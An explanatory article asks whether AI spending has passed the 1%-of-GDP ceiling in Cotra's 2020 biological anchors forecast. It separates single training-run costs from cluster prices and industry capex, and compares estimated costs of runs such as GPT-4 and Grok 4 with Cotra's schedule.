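# AI capital spending as a share of GDP, compared with the spending ceiling in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

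## What is being compared: one training run, one data center and a year of investment

Companies that develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centers and electrical equipment. By 2026 a handful of them were investing well over 2% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States each year, mostly in AI infrastructure. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long forecast of when AI might transform the world. The forecast assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy to train a single AI model. The 2% figure is the total annual investment of several companies, so it does not show that the industry has exceeded Cotra's limit.

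### How the forecast works

Cotra wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her biological anchors model starts from how engineers train a neural network, which is to give it an enormous number of tries at a task and adjust its internal settings slightly after each one. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody could afford that many.

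Nobody knows how many computations it would take to train a transformative AI model, so Cotra based her guesses on biology. Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains the most heavily weighted guesses. They assume a model about ten times the size of a human brain. The computation needed then depends on how long each try at a task lasts, since a million tries at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million tries at a one-second task. A much higher guess is that training would need about as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Cotra had six guesses, the "anchors" in the forecast's title, and spread her probability over them.

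On the other side of the comparison stands the computation that someone could afford in a given year. It is a product of three things:

*affordable computation = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency*

The dollars are what Cotra calls willingness to spend, the most that any actor would pay for the computation of one training run in a given year. FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much researchers have reduced the computation needed for the same result since 2020. (Cotra lowers the requirement over time instead of raising the supply, which is arithmetically equivalent.) For 2025, she assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion and that chips would deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a thousand times what GPT-3 used, before accounting for better algorithms.

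The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the weighted share of Cotra's guesses that falls below the amount affordable that year. Karnofsky reports that Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

The three factors multiply, so spending ten times as much has the same effect as making chips ten times cheaper. Unlike the other two factors, though, spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so the forecast includes a spending ceiling. Once the largest training run costs 1% of GDP, willingness to spend grows only as fast as GDP, and nearly all further progress has to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

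Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a brain, on tasks where each try takes days or months, would cost about a million trillion dollars. At those prices, 1% of US GDP in 2026 would pay for roughly one three-millionth of the run. The gap is smaller for less demanding anchors, but for the expensive ones no plausible budget would cover the training run without decades of progress in hardware and software.

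The model treats computing power as the bottleneck, which Karnofsky lists as one of the ways the model could be too optimistic. A lab also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system enough tries at the tasks that matter. The spending ceiling doesn't cover any of these.

### Three sums of money

Discussions of "AI spending" often confuse the cost of one training run, the cost of a data center, and the total invested in AI in a year. For airlines, the equivalent figures are the cost of flying one plane across the Atlantic, the price of the plane, and what all airlines together spend on new planes in a year.

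A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, and the largest runs last for months. Cotra's model counts only the cost of that computation, which excludes salaries and the experiments and abandoned attempts that come before the final run. A company that rents its chips can take this cost from its invoice. If it owns them, it has to calculate the run's amortized cost, which is the share of the purchase price that corresponds to the share of the chips' working life the run used.

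The chips that carry out a training run sit in a data center, connected so closely that many thousands of them can work on one computation. Together they form a cluster, whose cost is the full purchase price of the hardware, usually with the building and the power supply. After the run, the owner can use the cluster to train the next model, run experiments or answer customers' requests. One can argue that the price of the cluster is the real cost of a run, since somebody has to find all of that money before the run can begin, but it is much larger than the amortized cost.

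Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centers, have the most capex in this field: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, with Oracle often counted as the fifth. Their capex pays for many clusters at once, as well as ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

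Some hyperscalers, such as Google, are also AI labs, the organizations that train the most advanced models. Other labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers. The chips behind an OpenAI model may therefore appear in Microsoft's capex while OpenAI records only the rent, so adding the rent to the capex would count the same chips twice.

The three sums can be far apart even when all the money is spent on the same kind of machine. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a cluster costs $10 billion and lasts four years. A training run that occupies the whole cluster for three months uses a sixteenth of its life, so the run's amortized cost is $625 million, plus electricity. If the industry builds twenty such clusters in a year, it invests $200 billion, which is 320 times that $625 million.

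Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, defines willingness to spend as the money companies will put into AI chips and data centers, and credits Cotra with more or less predicting the data center boom. In Cotra's model, the phrase refers to spending on one training run. The difference may matter little when Alexander compares growth rates, because the two sums grow at the same pace if the largest run always takes the same share of the industry's hardware. But a ceiling is a level, so it matters a great deal that one sum is several hundred times the other.

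The substitution also changes the formula. Alexander multiplies spending and chip performance by the length of the training run, a factor he says Cotra ignored. He needs it because the price of a stock of chips doesn't show how long they will be used to train one model. When spending means the cost of the run itself, it already accounts for length, since doubling the hours doubles the cost.

### GDP and the one percent line

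*Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, defines GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labor and property located in a country. GDP and capex are both flows, measured as amounts per year. A cluster is a stock, something that exists at a point in time, and it took perhaps two or three years of capex to build.

Dividing one flow by another over the same period gives a meaningful percentage. Dividing a stock by a flow is more likely to mislead. For example, the value of every AI chip installed since 2020, divided by GDP for 2026 alone, would give a large percentage, and the same calculation in later years could give a higher one even if annual chip purchases didn't grow. A training run is a single project, and Cotra's ceiling compares its total cost with one year of GDP.

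The table gives nominal US GDP, measured in each year's prices. The figures are averages of quarterly estimates from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, as republished in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*.

| Year | Nominal US GDP | 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $21.4 trillion | $214 billion |
| 2023 | $27.8 trillion | $278 billion |
| 2024 | $29.4 trillion | $294 billion |
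| 2025 | $30.9 trillion | $309 billion |
| 2026 (first three quarters, annual rate) | $32.5 trillion | $325 billion |

The ceiling has risen by about half in six years, from $214 billion to $325 billion. Inflation accounts for a good part of the rise, and the starting point was low because the pandemic cut output sharply in the spring of 2020. Cotra worked in 2020 dollars, but a percentage of GDP needs no inflation adjustment as long as the spending and the GDP are both in the same year's prices. The cost of a 2026 training run should therefore be compared with $325 billion.

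Statisticians will keep revising these GDP figures, but hardly by enough to matter here. In June 2026, FRED showed a 2025 total about $100 billion lower than the one in the table, which lowers the 1% value by $1 billion. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of nominal growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 5.6% to 6.2%. The table predates that revision, which would add less than $0.2 billion to the 1% value for 2026.

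Quarterly figures can cause a more serious error. American statisticians publish quarterly GDP at an annual rate, which BEA's *Visual Essay* (2026) explains as what the total would be if the quarter's activity continued for a full year. The $33.0 trillion that Equibles lists for the third quarter of 2026 is therefore about four times what the country produced in those three months. Companies report quarterly capex without this scaling. If a company spends $50 billion in a quarter, dividing that by $33.0 trillion gives 0.15% of GDP, but the company is investing at an annual rate of 0.6%.

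The "2% of GDP" figure compares the size of AI investment with the size of the economy. It is not AI investment's share of what the country produces, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton described AI investment as a big contributor to third-quarter growth but judged its net contribution more modest because so much of the money was spent on imported goods. Economists who choose a different numerator or denominator get a different percentage.

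### Past the ceiling, or nowhere near it

Cotra's ceiling for 2026 is $325 billion. The yearly capex of the largest companies is more than twice that, while the largest training runs with published cost estimates come to a small fraction of it. People using accurate figures can therefore disagree about whether AI spending has passed the ceiling, depending on whether they count company capex or the cost of a training run.

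The disagreement is over which quantity the ceiling applies to. Cotra applied it to a single training run, and as the model is worded, that is the quantity to check. But the ceiling reflects the idea that an economy will spend only a limited share of its output on AI, and the industry's total investment is also evidence about that limit. The forecast's dates depend partly on which quantity is used. If total investment has already reached the limit, spending, one of the model's three factors, can now grow only as fast as the economy. It can still grow much faster than that for a long time if the limit applies only to the largest run.

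## The spending schedule and one percent ceiling in the 2020 model

The ceiling belongs to a spending schedule that runs from 2025 to 2100. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, described the work as a draft and released it in four parts, along with a spreadsheet that readers could fill in with their own assumptions. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.) Four numbers in the spreadsheet determine willingness to spend:

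- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars.
- Its cost doubles every two years after that.
- Its cost can't exceed 1% of frontier GDP, the yearly output of the world's largest national economy.
- Frontier GDP grows by 3% a year after inflation.

Cotra based the starting cost on recent training runs, the doubling time on the balance sheets of technology companies, and the ceiling on government megaprojects. The 3% growth rate is close to the US average over the past few decades.

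### One billion dollars in 2025

When Cotra was writing, the most expensive training run in any published paper had cost about $1 million. That run produced AlphaStar, a program from the AI lab DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. The $1 million figure appears in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on computation in AI forecasting. To grow from $1 million to $1 billion in five years, spending would have to double ten times, or once every six months.

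Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), quotes her defense of that pace. Cotra guessed that companies had already carried out unpublished training runs two to eight times larger than AlphaStar's, for products such as Google Translate. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She also thought there was enough excitement about the technology for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that yielded only promising research results or a modest commercial return.

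That argument supports a few hundred million dollars better than a billion. Cotra's conservative version of the forecast has a $300 million run in 2025. She based the step to $1 billion on the recent growth of spending and on the fact that companies like Google could afford it. Her evidence for that growth included a 2018 OpenAI analysis finding that the computation in the largest runs was doubling every few months. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report by a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calls the OpenAI figure too aggressive and points to signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published its analysis.

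One early reader of the draft thought $1 billion was closer to an upper bound than to a prediction. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, a $1 billion run implies a $10 billion project. Google's research and development budget was then $26 billion a year. Cotra became a little less confident in the $1 billion figure in 2022, after technology shares fell.

The schedule starts in 2025 because Cotra expected spending to grow very fast until then and more slowly afterwards. It dates each run by when it is completed. She expected companies to take some time to publish record-size runs, so the largest published run in a given year may be smaller than the largest completed one.

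### A doubling every two years

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much more a company would be willing and able to spend if it had already worked its way up to $1 billion training runs and saw a chance that a larger one would produce a transformative model.

Cotra estimated how much a company could spend on training a transformative model by looking at how much money technology companies had. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies had market values of roughly ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, which would add another $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that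 by about 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project.

Those hundreds of billions would have to cover the whole project, including salaries, data and small experiments as well as the final training run. Cotra estimated that in 2020 a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, since developers have more reason to economize on everything else as the final run gets more expensive. At a ratio of five, a $500 billion project would leave $100 billion for the final run, the amount she settled on for 2040. A ratio of ten would require a $1 trillion project, more than the cash and loans in her example would cover. The $100 billion figure therefore depends on a fairly low ratio or on a company much richer than those of 2019.

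Spending that grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 doubles 6.6 times in 15 years, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years". The rounding matters over 15 years, because spending that doubles exactly every two years would reach $181 billion in 2040, almost twice the $100 billion endpoint.

Cotra's estimate of willingness to spend for 2040 is the amount a company would pay for a training run if it believed that transformative AI was within reach. A company that expects only a better chatbot from its next run has much less reason to spend $100 billion on it. Actual spending could fall short of the schedule because money is tight or because company leaders don't believe transformative AI is within reach.

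### Why there is a ceiling, and why it is one percent

Without a ceiling, the cost of the largest run would keep doubling every two years and would equal US GDP by 2057.

The growth rates of the 2010s would have led to the same impossible result much sooner. *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the earlier trend and found that the cost of a cutting-edge model would pass US GDP in June 2026. Even if the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only eleven months later, in May 2027.

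Carey used a 1% limit before Cotra did, in a 2018 analysis described in *Transformative AI and Compute*. He extrapolated the growth of AI spending and assumed that it would stop at a megaproject costing 1% of US GDP. He estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, or until 2028 at the latest.

Cotra took her limit from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which by her figures cost about 1.7% and 3.6% of one year's GDP. Such projects indicate how much a rich country will devote to a single technology that it considers urgent. She reasoned that transformative AI would be worth more than either, both economically and strategically, and so allowed for a project that costs 1% of GDP every year for five years. In total, that is 5% of one year's GDP. She then assumed that the project as a whole costs five times as much as its final run, which leaves 1% of one year's GDP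 for the run:

*1% of GDP per year × 5 years ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP*

The same percentage thus applies to both the project's yearly budget and the total cost of its final run. The model uses only the run's cost. The yearly budget is more like the capital expenditure that companies report, but it covers one project, not a whole industry.

The ceiling applies to what one actor spends on computation for one final training run, so other companies' runs don't count towards it. If four companies each spent 0.5% of GDP on a training run in the same year, they would spend 2% of GDP in total, but each would be at only half the ceiling. If they pooled that money for a single run, they would presumably count as one actor and spend twice the ceiling.

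The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo is the weakest part of this argument, because governments paid for those projects out of taxes, whereas the schedule up to 2040 depends on what a company can raise. When the largest training run reaches 1% of GDP, it costs around $400 billion in 2020 dollars, and with the same factor of five the whole project costs about $2 trillion. The company in Cotra's example could raise perhaps $600 billion. Reaching the ceiling would therefore require either government funding or a company several times larger than any in 2019. Cotra expected AI companies to grow, but she gave no separate argument that they would grow that much.

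### When the schedule reaches the ceiling

The saturation date, the year in which the largest run first costs 1% of GDP, is not one of the model's inputs. It follows from the four numbers. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and at 3% growth it would be $24.3 trillion in 2025, still in 2020 dollars. One percent of that is $243 billion. If *t* is the number of years after 2025, then in billions of dollars:

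*cost of the largest run = 1 × 2^(t/2)*

*spending ceiling = 243 × 1.03^t*

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

*t = ln 243 ÷ (½ ln 2 − ln 1.03) = 5.493 ÷ 0.317 ≈ 17.3*

Spending therefore reaches the ceiling in 2042, at about $406 billion. The table shows the path in 2020 dollars, assuming spending doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling.

| Year | Largest training run | Ceiling (1% of GDP) | Run as a share of GDP |
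|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.0 billion | $243 billion | 0.004% |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $250 billion | 0.006% |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $282 billion | 0.02% |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $327 billion | 0.1% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $379 billion | 0.5% |
| 2045 | $439 billion | $439 billion | 1% |

From 2042, the ceiling limits growth in willingness to spend to 3% a year, so it takes 23 years to double instead of two. Without the ceiling, the training run in 2045 would cost just over $1 trillion.

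Comparing the first two rows with actual training costs requires adjusting for inflation. American prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the $1 billion for 2025 is about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars. The amount for 2026 is about $1.8 billion in 2026 dollars.

Cotra thus predicted that the largest training run in 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion, or about 0.6% of that year's $325 billion ceiling. A run that costs less than 1% of the ceiling is therefore no evidence against her forecast. The ceiling is useful for measuring how much room is left for growth, but actual runs have to be compared with the $1.8 billion to tell whether spending is ahead of the forecast or behind it.

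### How firm the date is

On this schedule, the ratio of the largest run's cost to the ceiling grows by about 37% a year. Because this growth is so fast, the date when spending reaches the ceiling is rather insensitive to the ceiling's level. Doubling the ceiling, or halving the cost of the run in 2025, delays that date by only 2.2 years, and a tenfold error in either would shift it by about seven years. If GDP grew by 2% a year after 2025 instead of 3%, spending would reach the ceiling only about six months earlier.

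The doubling time has more influence, and two versions of it have been published. Cotra's spreadsheet template uses two years, as does Epoch AI's summary, but Hadshar gives Cotra's figure as 2.5 years. In Hadshar's account, Cotra arrived at two years for 2025 to 2040 and then assumed that growth would slow as spending approached the ceiling. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post and confirmed that it made sense to treat 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. A run that costs $1 billion in 2025 would cost $64 billion in 2040 if spending doubled every 2.5 years, and about $181 billion if it doubled every two years. Cotra's figure of $100 billion falls between the two.

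Here is what happens to the saturation date when one assumption changes and the others stay as they are:

| Assumption | Ceiling reached in |
|---|---|
| The four numbers above | 2042 |
| $300 million in 2025 (Cotra's conservative figure) | 2046 |
| Growth that gives exactly $100 billion in 2040 | 2045 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2047 |
| Ceiling of 0.5% of GDP | 2040 |
| Ceiling four times as high | 2047 |

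All these dates assume that spending grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling and then slows abruptly. But according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra modeled spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with logistic curves, which rise at a steady exponential rate at first and then gradually flatten. The two years in the spreadsheet are labeled as the doubling time "at start of period", which fits this description.

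A curve like this approaches the ceiling without reaching it, so it has no exact saturation date. On an ordinary logistic curve that starts with the same $1 billion and the same growth rate, the largest run costs half the ceiling in 2042 and 90% of it in 2049. In 2040 it costs about $124 billion, which is much closer to Cotra's $100 billion than the table's $181 billion is. Other curves in the same family can flatten earlier and take longer to approach the ceiling. An abrupt ceiling would stop the two-year doubling in 2042, but under a gradual slowdown spending would still be well below 1% of GDP that year.

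Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) independently arrived at nearly the same date. It adopted Cotra's threshold, which it put at $233 billion (1% of US GDP in 2021), and forecast when the computation for the most expensive training run would cost more than that. The best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. The dates agree partly by luck. Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $380 million, well under half of Cotra's figure, but it also expected faster growth afterward, with costs doubling about every 18 months, and the two differences nearly cancel. The interval of almost thirty years is a better indication of the uncertainty than the agreement between the two dates.

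### Whose GDP

Soon after Cotra released the draft, one reader objected to measuring the ceiling against a national economy. The reader argued that the spending would probably come from multinational corporations, which see themselves as global and depend more on the world economy than on any one country's, so the limit should be a share of world output. The reader thought this would raise the ceiling by two or three doublings at most, which adds four to six years of growth at Cotra's pace. Even if the world economy split into blocs, with Chinese companies dominant in China and American ones elsewhere, the reader expected a ceiling about four times as high.

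Raising the ceiling fourfold moves the date when spending reaches it from 2042 to 2047. The increase would matter more in a dispute over whether current spending has already reached the ceiling, because the answer depends directly on the ceiling's level.

The reader wasn't certain the objection held up. A corporation has no army or pension system to pay for, so it could put a much larger fraction of its resources into AI than a government could, but it controls far less than a whole economy. The reader guessed that these considerations roughly balance, and that about 1% of total GDP would be available for such a project after all.

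Cotra replied that she had considered using world output, but when she tried it she wanted to lower the percentage, because people coordinate less well globally than at the scale of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more reference points.

National GDP is a sensible scale for a forecaster to use, because countries have carried out megaprojects and the world as a whole has not. But that only makes it convenient, and it doesn't identify anything that would stop a company from spending more. Alphabet earns money in most of the world's countries, and its directors don't base data center approvals on US GDP. The 1% ceiling is an estimate of how much effort a society will put into one project, based on very few precedents. Someone who finds those precedents unconvincing has little reason to prefer 1% to 0.3% or 3%.

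Cotra thought a better method would start with the company instead of the country. One would estimate how much a transformative model would add to the world economy, how much of that gain its developer could keep as profit, and how large the biggest AI companies would be by then, and use these estimates to work out how much it would be rational for a company to invest. The reader suspected that companies might spend more than that, because owners sometimes spend money for reasons other than profit. Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend less, because a transformative model could be more profitable than anything before it, and a company might be unable to raise as much capital as the opportunity justified.

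## Cost estimates for the largest training runs, 2023 to 2026

The direct way to test Cotra's schedule is to compare it with what the largest training runs have cost. Labs seldom publish these costs, so outsiders estimate them from what the labs disclose. Most public estimates trace back to Epoch AI, so two of them can agree simply because they share an assumption.

### How to estimate the cost of a run

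A training run's computing cost is its total chip-hours multiplied by the price of running one chip for one hour. For example, 100,000 chips running for 100 days use 240 million chip-hours.

If a lab reveals how many chips it used and for how long, the chip-hours follow at once. Sometimes outsiders can estimate only the FLOP, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

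*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% utilization in ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

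If the lab owns its chips, the price of an hour is the value they lose in that time, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, base the loss of value on progress in hardware. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so a chip is worth about 28% less after a year. With their numbers filled in, the formula for hardware is roughly:

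*amortized cost = value of the hardware at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years*

A three-month run therefore uses up about 8% of the value of the hardware, which includes the AI chips, the servers around them and the network that links them. On average, the chips account for 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and electricity for about 10%.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and staff for four models. Researchers' pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total. Cotra's schedule excludes pay, and so do the estimates below.

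### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The two most expensive training runs that companies had announced by early 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Both models came out in 2023. Cottier and colleagues also priced runs at public rental rates, which gave estimates about twice as high on average. They consider these estimates too high for most leading labs, which own their chips or have private rental deals.

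Cotra's schedule has no entry for 2023, but steady growth from the $80 million run she thought likely by the end of 2021 to the $1 billion run in her schedule for 2025 implies roughly $250 million in 2023, or $290 million in that year's prices. GPT-4 cost about a seventh of that amount and Gemini Ultra about a tenth. Both would still be far below it if their costs were doubled to match rental prices.

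Cottier and colleagues estimated, however, that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training computation at the time of release. Using rental prices gave nearly the same rate, 2.5. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips raised the rate to about 3. The cost of those chips is harder to estimate because Google doesn't sell them.

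If the cost of the most expensive announced run grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. None of the public estimates for 2024 runs is that high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs for the models it released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025 cost about $500 million in total.

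### Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run for which there is a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI put the cost at $490 million using two methods, both based on an estimate that the run used 246 million H100-hours.

- **Rental:** An H100 rented for between $1.90 and $2.20 an hour, so 246 million hours cost about $490 million.
- **Ownership:** Epoch AI estimated how much value the chips lost during the run and added the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity comes to between $25 million and $62 million. The total is again $490 million.

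The agreement supports the estimated price of a chip-hour but not the estimated number of chip-hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from what it knew about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and from an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It describes xAI's statements as often vague.

The number of chip-hours may be too low. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed 57% utilization, well above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. At 35%, the run would have taken 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. Chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, and xAI may have done some of the training that way, which would shrink the discrepancy. Still, the cost estimate for Grok 4 could easily be off by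 half or more.

Cotra's figure for 2025 is about $1.25 billion in 2025 prices. Grok 4 cost 39% of that by Epoch AI's estimate, or 64% by the higher one. By either estimate, the cost of the largest run was closer to her forecast in 2025 than in 2023. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive run grew almost threefold a year, near the top of Cottier and colleagues' interval, although a growth rate based on two runs is uncertain.

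The forecast's spending ceiling, 1% of US GDP, was $309 billion in 2025. The estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4 was 0.16% of that.

### The largest run of 2026

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the maximum stood at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million. Malik, in *70 Years of AI*, gives a maximum of $388 million for the same database through 2025. Hence the known record had barely moved, if at all. (Both numbers are below the $490 million for Grok 4, and inflation accounts for only about $30 million of the difference.)

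Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training of closed models is limited after early 2025. A run that no one can estimate doesn't appear in the database, so the database doesn't show that the largest runs stopped growing.

To work around the secrecy, Epoch AI infers the computation used to train some models from their scores on standard tests, on the grounds that models with similar scores probably needed similar amounts. This gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour, that would cost about $60 million, which is roughly consistent with Amodei's remark that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The method works less well for a model that beats all the earlier ones, because no earlier model has similar scores.

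Prices also give some evidence about training costs. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares what Anthropic charges for its Mythos 5 model with the cost of running models of various sizes. It gives a guess of 1.3 trillion for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that Mythos 5 uses for each piece of text. Even if that guess is right, the training cost also depends on how much data Anthropic used, which can't be worked out from the price.

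The cost of the largest run of 2026 therefore has to be extrapolated. If the record grew 2.4-fold from Grok 4, the run would cost about $1.2 billion. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year, which would bring the run to $1.7 billion. It also reported that the computation in frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than costs because each dollar buys about 40% more computation every year. The table compares these figures with Cotra's. All are in the prices of the year concerned, except for the small difference between 2025 and 2026 prices in the last row.

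| Run | Estimated cost | Cotra's schedule | Run as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | $30 million | about $290 million | 0.01% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | about $290 million | 0.01% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | $1.25 billion | 0.16% |
| Largest run of 2026 (extrapolated) | $1.2–1.7 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.4–0.5% |

If the extrapolation is about right, the cost of the largest runs had nearly caught up with the forecast's spending schedule by 2026 and would exceed it by 2027 at either growth rate.

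### What counts as the run

When Cotra wrote her report, language models learned almost entirely by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, is still the foundation, but labs now add a great deal of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Labs also use synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, and run many smaller experiments to test what works before committing to a large run.

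Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing spending went into final training runs. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, based on reports of the company's cloud bill and on the likely training costs of the models it released. The other two, the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

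| Company | Research spending on computation | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's percentage is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the percentage falls to about 12%. Each percentage covers all the models a company released over roughly a year, so the largest single run accounted for a smaller share.

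Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run, which fits Cotra's definition, since the model learns from its own attempts just as it learns from text. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pretraining because the model has to write out its attempts word by word, which chips do at low utilization. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The middle of the first range makes each FLOP about two and a half times as expensive as in pretraining, and the middle of the second about eight times. So as labs do more reinforcement learning, the cost of a run rises faster than its FLOP count, and cost estimates become less certain.

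Synthetic data is harder to classify. Denain and Wu exclude the cost of generating it from the final run. Cotra's definition excludes it too, because she treated data as part of the whole project's budget. One could object that a lab that uses a large model to write training text has only moved some of the learning to another machine. The widest definition would include all research computing, which for OpenAI was about $9 billion in 2025, according to a projection that Epoch AI cites. That is seven times Cotra's figure for the year but only 3% of the ceiling. Spending is therefore ahead of her schedule if all research computing counts and behind it if only the final run does, but it is far below 1% of GDP either way.

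Research spending can also grow while the largest run shrinks. Each earlier GPT model used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Total spending, which Alexander uses in his retrospective to track the largest run, would not have shown this drop.

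In deriving her ceiling of 1% of GDP, Cotra assumed that a whole project, including salaries, would cost five times as much as its final training run. OpenAI's research computing alone cost ten times as much as its final runs. If that ratio held for a megaproject, Cotra's reasoning would put the ceiling at 0.5% of GDP. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's research budget pays for several projects at once and for work that will only be useful in later models.

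### What whole companies spend on computation

A lab's total spending on computation in a year is an upper limit on the cost of any single training run completed within that year, and it is better documented than the cost of individual runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Media reports put its 2025 spending at $16 billion.

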